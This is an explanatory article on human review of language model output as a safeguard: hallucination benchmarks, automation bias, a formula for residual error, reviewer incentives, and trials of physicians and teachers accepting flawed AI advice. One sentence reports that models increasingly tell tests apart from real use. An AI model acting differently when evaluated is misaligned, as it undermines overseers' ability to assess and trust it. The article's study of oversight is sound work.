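# Human verification of language model output as a safeguard against errors

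## What human verification of model output is

In human verification of language model output, or human review, a person inspects what a model has produced and accepts, corrects or rejects it, before or after it takes effect. A large language model is a program that generates text, code or a plan of action in reply to a request, using patterns extracted from a very large body of writing. Hospitals, law firms, banks and public agencies that use such models for consequential work usually promise that a person checks the result, on the assumption that people notice when a model is wrong.

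Suppose a client asks a lawyer whether a court would enforce a clause in an employment contract. A model has drafted a three-page answer that summarises the clause, concludes that a court would probably enforce it, and cites six earlier decisions. The lawyer has the draft and the contract, and she can consult a database of court decisions, the client's file and her colleagues. She has to decide whether the six decisions exist, whether they support what the draft attributes to them, whether any decision it omits supports the opposite conclusion, and whether the draft's conclusion follows. Then she signs the draft, amends it or rejects it. Looking up six citations takes minutes, but searching for an omitted decision could take all afternoon and has no clear stopping point. The time, skill and money needed to establish whether an output is right are its verification cost, which varies greatly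 from one possible error to the next, even within one short memorandum.

Stein's essay *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, which credits three AI tools as co-authors, describes much the same task done without verification. An office worker pastes a contract clause into an assistant, skims a confident explanation with citations, ignores a notice that advises checking with a professional, and sends an email based on the explanation. The phrase "human in the loop", which organisations often use, covers any arrangement in which a person must take part before an automated result takes effect, whether or not that person checks it. It therefore covers both the lawyer and the office worker, although only the lawyer verified the output.

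Human review can be judged by whether reviewers catch errors in what models produce now, and by whether they will still catch them as models become more accurate, more capable and more heavily used. A durable safeguard is a check that keeps the harm from errors acceptably low through all those changes. A review step might work well this year and fail in two years, because reviewers who rarely see errors stop looking for them, or because there is more output than reviewers have time to read.

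### When the person looks

The lawyer's task is an example of approval before use, because nothing reaches the client until she has accepted it. In principle, this can stop every error before it does harm, but the firm can send out work only as fast as she can read it.

A reviewer can check a sample of the output instead of all of it. For example, a partner at a firm that produces 1,000 drafts a month might read a random 100 of them. Even a partner who never misses a mistake will then catch only about a tenth of the wrong drafts. The sample mainly provides an estimate of how often the model errs, and small samples estimate rare errors badly. If one draft in a hundred is wrong, a random sample of 50 contains no wrong drafts about 60% of the time.

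Live monitoring suits multi-step work, such as that of an agent (a model that carries out tasks using tools like files, browsers and code). A person watches the steps as they happen and can interrupt. The protection depends on whether the person understands and reacts to a step before the agent takes the next one.

In an audit, the reviewer examines a record of output that has already taken effect. The firm might reread last quarter's advice, write to the clients it misinformed and change how it uses the model. An audit can be slow and thorough, but it cannot recover a payment that a fraudster has spent or undo an operation on a patient. Organisations can combine these arrangements, with approval for the riskiest outputs and sampling for routine ones. A claim that "a human reviews the output" does not specify which of them is in use.

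### Why there are still errors to catch

Language models have improved greatly, but people still need to check their drafts. One reason is that every model lacks some of the information its users ask for, and many models answer anyway. A fluent statement that is false or has no basis in its sources is usually called a hallucination.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests AI models, measures this habit with a test called AA-Omniscience. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version asks a model 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, without access to tools such as web search. A second model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The firm then computes a "hallucination rate", which *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* explains as the proportion of wrong answers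 among all responses that were not correct, including refusals. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A month earlier, it had reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

It would be a mistake to read these figures as saying that 59% of Astra's answers are false. The rate leaves out every question that the model got right. If a model answers 70 questions in 100 correctly, a rate of 59% applies to the remaining 30 and yields about 18 false answers. The firm's published scores allow a similar conversion for real models:

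| Model | Questions answered correctly | Rate of guessing wrongly on the rest | False answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% or more | 59% | about 20 or fewer |

The 65% figure for Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, follows from its overall score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Astra ranked above Opus for correct answers, which gives the bound in the last row. The firm removed questions that models now answered easily, so these numbers don't predict how often a model will be wrong in routine office work.

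The last column matters most to a reviewer, and its values do not always fall as models improve. Carbon answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Argon but gave more than twice as many false answers. The rate for OpenAI's models has moved in both directions. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the older version of the test. On the newer version, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

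Part of the explanation is how developers grade their models. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, it argued that a test that gives credit for right answers and does not penalise wrong ones rewards models, and the laboratories that train them, for attempting every question. But a more cautious model may also answer fewer questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon answered 50% of questions correctly on the older version of the test, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Their overall scores were nearly equal, at 42 and 43, but they would leave a reviewer with quite different work. When Argon failed to give a correct answer, it mostly admitted that it did not know, which anybody can see. GPT-6 Astra gave about 19 false answers per 100 questions, against 7 or 8 for Argon, and these are harder to spot because false answers look much like true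 ones.

A developer's own "hallucination rate" may measure something different from what a buyer expects. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Artificial Analysis's figure for the same model was 51%.

Models sometimes fail at tasks they usually get right, so missing knowledge does not explain every error. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models repeatedly on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts were grouped into families of four close variants. On single tries, the five best models scored between 96% and 98%. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across repeats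 and variants to earn credit for a family. The best result was 92.4%, which Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results apply more to work with images than to legal memoranda. Still, a lawyer who gets one correct answer from a tool cannot conclude that its next answer to the same question will also be correct.

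The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the wider literature that more than 100 experts helped to produce, similarly describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged". Systems that answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science may struggle to count objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in a long workflow. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that the mistakes are in the hard parts of a draft. Testing before release cannot entirely replace the reviewer either, because the report also finds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

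Some errors contain no false statement. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models six workplace scenarios in which two things occurred together but the data could not show that one caused the other. The models declined to draw a causal conclusion in 92% to 100% of trials when the request called for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when it called for practical advice. A short follow-up request to reconsider the causal relationship restored their caution in at least 71% of cases for every model. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. Fact-checking alone could miss this kind of error, because every figure in such a recommendation could be accurate and the recommendation still unfounded.

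### Automation bias

Human reviewers can also be subject to automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. Researchers encountered this problem in control rooms and cockpits decades before chatbots were in common use. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out a contradiction in how designers automated industrial processes. They installed a control system because it did the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that it was doing the job properly. Operators also had to take over when the system failed, using skills that automation gave them no chance to practise.

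In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. According to Okumura's summary, they distinguished complacency, a tendency to rely on the automated advice, from bias, a tendency to adopt it without independent verification. They explained both by how people allocate limited attention. People are especially likely to skip the independent check under heavy mental load.

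Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice from an automated system. Stein mentions pilots who obeyed incorrect cockpit alerts although their instruments contradicted them, and physicians who replaced a correct diagnosis with the wrong one that a decision aid suggested. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when a crew overlooks a fault because no warning light came on. The lawyer makes a commission error if she relies on a ruling that the model invented, and an omission error if she overlooks a contrary ruling because the draft never mentioned it. Checking the draft line by line protects her fairly well against invented rulings, but it cannot reveal the missing one because no line in the draft refers to it.

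The comparison with cockpits is limited. A warning light signals one condition, and a pilot can check it against other instruments. Okumura notes that a language model surrounds its advice with fluent explanation, which makes the advice more credible, and that it uses the same voice in every field, including those where the user has no procedure for checking it. Both differences would tend to make automation bias worse, but estimating how much worse requires experiments on deference to language models rather than analogy.

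### Effective and illusory review

A reviewer needs access to the evidence to check a model's output effectively. A lawyer checking a draft, for example, must be able to open the court decisions it cites. If she sees only the draft, or the same model's summary of the decisions, she can judge whether the text is coherent, but she has nothing outside the model's output to compare it with.

The reviewer also needs competence in the subject. Stein describes two ways a reviewer without it can go wrong. She may not know what a good answer looks like and so mistake polish for quality, or she may not realise that anything has failed and so have no reason to look closer. Experts are better placed because they have their own standards, against which an implausible answer stands out. Stein's example of a hiring manager suggests that this advantage can fade. A manager who lets a model summarise and rank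 the applicants reads fewer applications and becomes less certain what a strong candidate looks like.

Of the conditions that verification requires, time is the one organisations can most easily promise and then fail to provide. Checking an output can take longer than producing it. A lawyer who must approve forty memos in an eight-hour day has twelve minutes for each, which is enough to look up some citations but not to search for any relevant rulings the draft left out.

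Finally, the reviewer needs the power to reject. She has little power to do so if approving takes one click but rejecting means writing a justification and missing a deadline, or if the email has already been sent. Legal requirements for human oversight touch on several of these conditions, but a firm can formally comply and still leave its reviewer without the means to find an error or act on one. A person then signs off on the output, but it is about as reliable as it would have been without review.

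A memorandum carries the same signature whether the lawyer checked it or skimmed it, so telling the two apart requires measurement. Suppose that 10 in 100 drafts are wrong when they reach her, which makes the prevalence of errors 10%. If she finds and repairs 7 of the 10, her detection rate is 70% and her miss rate is 30%. If she also "corrects" 2 of the 90 sound drafts into error, her false correction rate is about 2%. The residual error is then 5%, from the 3 wrong drafts she missed and the 2 sound ones she made wrong. An organisation that counts only her corrections would see 9 changes and might assume that all of them were improvements.

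In ordinary work nobody knows how many errors a reviewer has missed. An organisation can find out by having a more thorough expert repeat the check, which is expensive, or by using planted errors, known mistakes added to the reviewer's work to measure or sustain detection. How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two have a shared blind spot, a kind of error that several checkers all tend to miss. If two lawyers both check the citations and neither searches for contrary rulings, the second lawyer's review adds almost no protection against a missing ruling.

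## How much protection a review step gives

The figures for the lawyer's drafts follow from a short formula. Let *p* be the prevalence of errors, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false correction rate. The reviewer misses errors in p(1 − d) of all items and spoils another (1 − p)f. If she correctly repairs everything she catches, then:

residual error = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

For the lawyer, the first term was 3 drafts in 100 and the second was 2. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses the same expression without the second term, because it assumes that a reviewer never damages a correct answer. Under that assumption, even the worst reviewer leaves the number of errors unchanged, but when f is above zero, a reviewer can add more errors than she removes.

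### When review reduces errors

Without review, the error rate is p. Review subtracts pd from it and adds (1 − p)f, so it lowers the error rate only if pd exceeds (1 − p)f, which happens when p is above the break-even prevalence of f/(d + f). A reviewer who catches 70% of errors (d = 0.7) and spoils 1% of sound items (f = 0.01) reduces errors only if more than 1.4% of the items are wrong before review. If she spoils 5% of sound items, the break-even prevalence rises to 6.7%.

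A detection rate of 70% is plausible for a hard task. Researchers have studied factory inspection for about a century, and See, Drury and colleagues report in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* that complex inspection tasks typically have error rates of 20% to 30%. They also report that inspectors miss defects much more often than they reject good parts. But false alarms can be common too. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, See found that 82 inspectors examining precision parts for nuclear weapons rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the good ones.

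A factory that rejects a good part scraps it, which costs money but puts nothing faulty into service, whereas a lawyer who rejects a sound paragraph usually writes another, which may be wrong. Only sound items that end up wrong count towards f, so f can be no higher than the rate at which people reject sound work.

A review step can require a high error rate before it reduces errors overall. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Overturning every flagged rating would have reduced errors only if more than about 19% of the ratings were wrong. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. One figure was correct,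 but recognising this required knowledge of an accounting distinction, and only 21% of people judged it correctly.

Language models that review other models' answers face the same trade-off. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not rise significantly. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. Self-review did little damage, mainly because the model did not act on 15 of its 18 false rejections when it revised the answers. If it had acted on all 18, accuracy would have fallen below its level without review.

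### A worked example

Suppose an organisation has a person review every item a model produces. The figures below are hypothetical, and the false correction rate is 1% throughout.

| | Early model | Better model | Better model, more output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 10,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Prevalence of errors | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Detection rate | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Errors before review | 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
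| Errors the reviewer misses | 300 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 90 | 99 | 1,980 |
| Errors after review | 390 | 159 | 3,180 |

With the early model, review reduces the number of errors by 61%, from 1,000 to 390. The organisation then adopts a model that makes a tenth as many errors, and detection falls to 40% because reviewers who rarely meet an error become worse at spotting one. The final product now has 159 errors, but the improvement comes entirely from the model. Without review it would have only 100, so review now introduces more errors than it removes.

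False corrections are the main cause, rather than the drop in detection. If the reviewers had still caught 70% of errors, they would have missed 30 and added 99, leaving 129 errors where there had been 100. Even a reviewer who caught every error would have reduced the total only from 100 to 99. A false correction rate of 1% added few errors compared with the 1,000 already there, but it adds about as many as the better model makes.

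A sensible reviewer might respond to a better model by changing less of its work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes this choice with signal detection theory, in which a reviewer suspects each statement to some degree and corrects it if the suspicion is above a threshold. A higher threshold lowers both d and f. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and on the ratio of right statements to wrong ones, which rises from 9:1 to 99:1 in the example.

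Assume that the reviewer in the example can still tell right from wrong as well as she could with the early model, and that both kinds of mistake are equally serious. Under the theory's usual assumptions, her best response to the better model is then to let detection fall to about 43% and false corrections to about 0.12%. This leaves about 69 errors where there were 100, so review still helps a little. A fall in detection to 40% therefore does not prove that a review step has stopped working. Review does harm in the example because false corrections do not fall along with detection, which means that the reviewer has become worse at telling right from wrong. An organisation that measures only the detection rate cannot distinguish the two cases.

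The last column of the table adds growth in volume, which is likely when a model becomes cheap and trusted enough for more kinds of work. The reviewers now miss 1,200 errors, four times as many as with the early model, although the new model is ten times as accurate. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that an institution observes only the errors it detects. In this example, reviewers caught 700 errors with the early model and catch 800 now, so a manager who looked at the log of corrections would see little change.

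Whether this counts as a decline in safety depends on what the organisation is trying to limit. The chance that any one item contains a missed error has fallen from 3% to 0.6%, so each client is better off. But Naito argues that severe or irreversible harm should be judged by the absolute number of failures. For example, if a hospital system can tolerate only a few serious medication errors a year, issuing twenty times as many prescriptions does not make it safer.

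### When review is worth its cost

A review step can reduce errors and still cost more than it saves. If each error causes a loss L and reviewing an item costs v, review saves money when L(pd − (1 − p)f) exceeds v. For the early model, pd − (1 − p)f is 0.061, so a $30 review saves money when an error costs more than about $490. With the better model and the cautious reviewer, who catches 43% of errors and spoils 0.12% of sound items, an error would have to cost more than about $9,700. For the reviewer in the second column of the table, the expression is negative, so review loses money however much an error costs, and the case for dropping or changing it gets stronger as that cost rises.

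Manufacturers have used a simpler version of this rule for decades. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, attributes it to the statistician W. Edwards Deming. A factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is higher than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and no parts if it is lower. This is the same as the earlier condition with a perfect inspector, for whom d is 100% and f is zero. Baudin adds that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess because most of it is damage to the company's reputation.

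Deming's rule also requires a stable process. Papadakis, an engineer who tested the rule on manufacturing cases, notes that it assumes continuous monitoring and excludes batches made while the process was out of control. The goal was to improve each process until inspection could stop, but in several of his examples full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. Stability may be harder to establish for a language model, since a new version or a new kind of request can change the error rate without any visible sign.

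### Why detection does not stay constant

Whether a reviewer finds an error depends partly on how long they look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how many minutes to spend checking each draft. In the main example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. The chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/5), so the first minutes of checking are the most productive. Checking saves time on average only if the model's error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

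A worker who knows the error rate and minimises total time would spend about 12 minutes on each draft from a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and would catch 92% of the errors. If the model improved to 1%, the same worker would spend about 50 seconds and catch 15%. In both cases, about 0.85% of the drafts would still be wrong after review. In Lijo's words, a better model makes the work "faster, not cleaner", until the model is accurate enough that the worker stops checking. To establish with 95% confidence that a model is that accurate, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

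The calculation assumes that the worker knows how often the model is wrong. A worker who believed that the 10% model erred only 1% of the time would also stop after 50 seconds, and about 8.5% of the drafts would go out wrong. The worker would appear to save 12 minutes per draft but would lose about 33 minutes on balance after someone dealt with the escaped errors. These predictions come from a mathematical model that leaves out false corrections, and the constant escape rate holds only approximately under other assumptions about how people search. Lijo's one experiment used a language model as the reviewer, so it does not show that people adjust their checking this way.

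The worker in Lijo's example counts every later cost, including those that fall on other people, but an employee may not. Yin and colleagues consider a reviewer whose pay depends on whether the final answer is right. Extra effort affects that pay only when the model has made a mistake, so the reward for effort shrinks as p falls. They prove that when pay rises linearly with accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Cutting the model's error rate to a tenth therefore raises that minimum tenfold. More elaborate schemes based only on accuracy may slow the growth, but the required payment still rises without limit.

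Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes related work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. An organisation might rationally accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps its reviewers engaged. Real reviewers may respond less to money than reviewers in these theoretical models do. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a chance at a bonus for accuracy, which made no meaningful difference. However, the bonus was only £0.75 and went to the top tenth, so the experiment is weak evidence about professionals whose pay or career depends on their reviews.

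Detection could also fall suddenly. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. They show that a small difference in her ability to verify, or in the quality of the AI, can change which option she chooses. If she is close to switching, a modest improvement in the AI could lead her to stop checking, which would reduce detection from a respectable level to zero.

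A detection rate measured with last year's model is therefore poor evidence of the rate with this year's model. An organisation that changes its model, workload or incentives needs to measure d and f again before it can claim the same protection.

### Adding a second reviewer

Adding a second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If each misses 30% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 30% of 30%, or 9%. But suppose that 20% of the errors are invisible to every reviewer and that each reviewer misses 12.5% of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall. Together they miss all of the invisible errors and 1.6% of the others, or about 21% of the total. A third reviewer would reduce this only to slightly more than 20%.

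Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) proved in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that if some software faults are harder to find than others, two applications of the same procedure both miss a larger share of faults than the product of their average miss rates, even if neither influences the other. The difference equals the variance of the miss rate across faults. An error that the first reviewer overlooks is more likely to be hard to see, so the second reviewer is more likely to overlook it too.

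A second reviewer also adds false corrections. In the worked example with the early model, suppose that each reviewer introduces errors into 1% of correct items and that any change by either one stands. Two reviewers with the shared blind spot would miss about 212 errors and add about 179, for a total of 391. One reviewer would leave 390, so the organisation would have doubled its review costs without reducing the number of errors.

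A second reviewer can catch most of the errors that the first one misses. Researchers who compile systematic reviews screen thousands of abstracts for relevant studies. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* summarises a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues in which one screener missed 13% of the relevant studies on average and two missed 3%. If the two screeners' misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 2% of the studies, so most of the misses were probably lapses that another reader could catch. The trial does not show how often two people would both miss an error that looks correct to anyone with their training.

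Separately written computer programs can also fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran a million test cases on 48 programs that AI coding agents had written from the same specification. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were unrelated. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

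In an extreme case, a second check adds no protection. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes software for processing a satellite catalogue in which two supposedly independent calculations used the same set of constants. They could never disagree about a satellite's status code, so comparing them could not reveal a mistake in the codes. A second pass over the data found the errors through checks such as reading the catalogue's own definitions. Similarly, if two lawyers rely on the same model's summary of a court decision, comparing their conclusions is unlikely to reveal a mistake in the summary.

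Littlewood and colleagues also show that two different procedures can catch more errors together than they would if their misses were unrelated, provided each is strong where the other is weak. Suppose that half of the errors in legal drafts are invented citations and half are omitted rulings. A lawyer who concentrates on citations misses 10% of the first kind and 50% of the second, or 30% overall. If two lawyers work this way, 13% of all errors get past both. If the second lawyer concentrates on contrary rulings instead and has the opposite miss rates, only 5% do. An organisation with two reviewers therefore has good reason to give them different tasks.

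### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every error a reviewer catches gets repaired. Huang and colleagues drop this assumption by multiplying the detection rate by the worker's own rate of success at the task. At the 75% rate in their illustrative example, the reviewer of the early model above would catch 700 errors but fix only 525, leaving 565 errors instead of 390. The experts in *EduPanel* often recognised a bad rating from the AI system without changing their own. Money spent on better detection is partly wasted if the people who receive the flags cannot fix the errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food assistance payments, treats detection and repair separately. When staff reviewed only the cases that AI had flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the error target if the AI detected 60% of detectable errors and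 staff corrected 80% of those. The number was the same when the AI detected 80% and staff corrected 60%.

Errors also differ in severity. Suppose that 900 of the early model's 1,000 errors cost $100 each and the other 100 cost $10,000 each. A reviewer who catches 75% of the $100 errors and 25% of the $10,000 errors detects 70% of all the errors but prevents only 29% of the loss. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software, where a procedure that is good at finding small faults may do little for reliability. Conversely, a reviewer who catches few errors overall may be well worth paying if she reliably catches the dangerous ones.

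The formula uses a fixed p, but the prospect of review can change it. An associate who knows that a partner will read every memorandum may check the model's citations before submitting it. If this reduces the share of wrong drafts from 10% to 6%, it prevents 400 wrong drafts in 10,000 before the partner reads any of them. Another associate may skip the check because the partner will read the memorandum. Neither effect appears in d or f, and measuring them would require comparing drafts from people who expect a review with drafts from people who do not.

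## Why reviewers accept wrong answers from a machine

The fact that a machine produced a wrong answer may have very little to do with why a reviewer accepts it. Suppose a lawyer reviewing a contract reads in a draft that a court struck down a similar clause in 2019, when the court upheld it. Her opinion of the contract will probably shift whoever wrote the draft, because people also absorb wrong information from colleagues and textbooks. Any further shift that occurs because she knows a model wrote it is an effect of the source.

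Discussions of automation bias often conflate the effect of wrong advice with the effect of believing that the advice came from a machine. Researchers can measure the first by comparing reviewers who receive wrong advice with reviewers who receive none. They can measure the second by giving all reviewers the same wrong advice and telling only some of them that it came from a machine. The distinction matters when designing a review step. If reviewers trust machines too much, telling them how often the machine is wrong may help. If any plausible wrong answer misleads them, such warnings will help less, and replacing the model with a junior associate who made the same mistakes would not help.

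### Physicians and flawed diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included critical evaluation of their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional reference sources. The researchers offered half of the physicians the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, they inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's public record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

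The scoring rewarded reasoning as well as the final answer. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians gave three likely diagnoses for each case with the findings for and against them, then chose a top diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. They earned a point for each plausible diagnosis and one or two points for each other answer, depending on its quality. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

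Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group chose the correct top diagnosis in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%, an adjusted gap of 18 points. These averages appear to cover all six cases, although the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the second group chose the correct top diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. Some of those physicians may not have read the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

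Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this design shows the effect of bad information more than the effect of automation. The design supports their view because both groups took their advice from the same model. The trial therefore cannot show how much of the gap is due to trust in machines. Scores might have fallen just as far if physicians had been told that the flawed recommendations came from a senior colleague or a textbook.

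The trial also had no group that worked without advice, so the 14-point gap that Qazi and colleagues reported does not measure how much harm wrong advice does compared with no advice. The error-free group's score includes whatever the good advice added. The other group went without that help on three cases, and would probably have scored lower even if its members had ignored every flawed recommendation. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another trial in Pakistan, in which physicians who could consult a model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Losing that benefit on half of the cases would lower a score by roughly 14 points, as much as the entire gap in the first trial. The match is partly luck, because the scores in the two trials differ enough to suggest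 that the cases were not equally hard.

These physicians also may not have shown automation bias, because relying on the model may have been reasonable. In the trial with an unaided group, the model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who consulted it. A physician who knew this would have good reason to follow the model in most cases. Her diagnoses would be better on average, but she would catch few of the model's mistakes. That may be acceptable if she uses the model as an adviser, but not if the hospital is relying on her to catch the model's errors.

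*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which accuracy was significantly lower with wrong AI recommendations than with none. The wrong advice therefore misled some people who would have been right on their own. Whether training protects against this remains open. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that every physician in the Qazi trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that training did not prevent the errors, but it cannot show whether training reduced them.

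### The same wrong answer under two labels

An experiment can isolate the effect of attributing advice to a machine by changing only the advice's label. In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians examined chest X-rays and received diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as AI output. Wrong advice made the physicians significantly less accurate under either label. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, while physicians with less expertise in the task did not.

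This result fits the reply by Zwaan and colleagues, but labels sometimes have a larger effect. A follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), found that physicians were more accurate when the label attributed the advice to an AI. All the advice was correct, so physicians who relied on it more would have done better, but the same reliance would have made them less accurate if the advice had been wrong.

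*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a much larger test of the label, with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work in their own subject with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. In the harsh condition, the student had four of five answers right and deserved an 8. In the lenient condition, the student had one right and deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had set the grade and others that an algorithmic grading system had. Each teacher then entered a grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one, a distance they call the grading fairness gap.

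A checklist next to the work marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so a teacher could calculate the fair grade with a simple sum. The experiment therefore measures whether teachers will overrule a grade when the evidence against it is in front of them, and provides little evidence about whether they can find errors.

In the harsh condition, the gap was 3 points for a teacher who left the grade at 5 and zero for one who raised it to 8. The average gap was 1.39 when the grade supposedly came from a colleague and 1.59 when it supposedly came from an AI, a difference of 0.20, or 14%. The 22% in the paper's abstract comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as their subject and county. The adjusted difference is 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

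On average, teachers left about 46% of the three-point error in place when they thought a colleague had made it, and about 53% when they thought an AI had. Hiding the fact that a machine set the grade would therefore have removed only a small part of the error that survived review. Goulas and colleagues had no group that graded without a suggestion, so some of the remaining error may reflect teachers who thought the work deserved less than 8 anyway. A review step can also fall short of the formula for residual error, which counts each item as either repaired or not, because reviewers may correct an error only partly. Many teachers changed the grade but still gave the student less than the work deserved.

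In the lenient condition, the gap was about 1.93 under the colleague's label and 1.81 under the AI label, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 0.63 points in one direction to 0.41 in the other, so the data do not rule out an AI effect as large as the one for harsh grades. However, a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between the two conditions. Dolan writes that teachers corrected overly generous grades "equally well" under both labels, which is true, but they corrected them less fully than harsh ones. About 60% of the error remained even when they thought an AI had made it. A school that guarded only against deference to harsh AI grades would miss the larger remaining error, which favoured students and came from teachers' reluctance to mark down.

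The teachers reported little faith in AI. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged 0.03 for belief that AI can grade fairly, −1.03 for willingness to let it grade, and −1.33 for whether this would be ethical. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. The ratings are group averages, so they do not show that the most distrustful teachers were the ones who deferred, but they suggest that an organisation cannot judge how vigilant its reviewers are by asking how much they trust the system.

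It is less clear why the label mattered only for harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI look competent, and in their analysis its perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both conditions, although the difference was smaller when the grade was harsh. The teachers also rated ability after entering their own grade, and may have adjusted the ratings to fit it. Alternatively, teachers may attribute a colleague's harsh grade to a slip or a bad mood but assume that an algorithm applied a rule. Nobody has tested this explanation in the experiment's setting.

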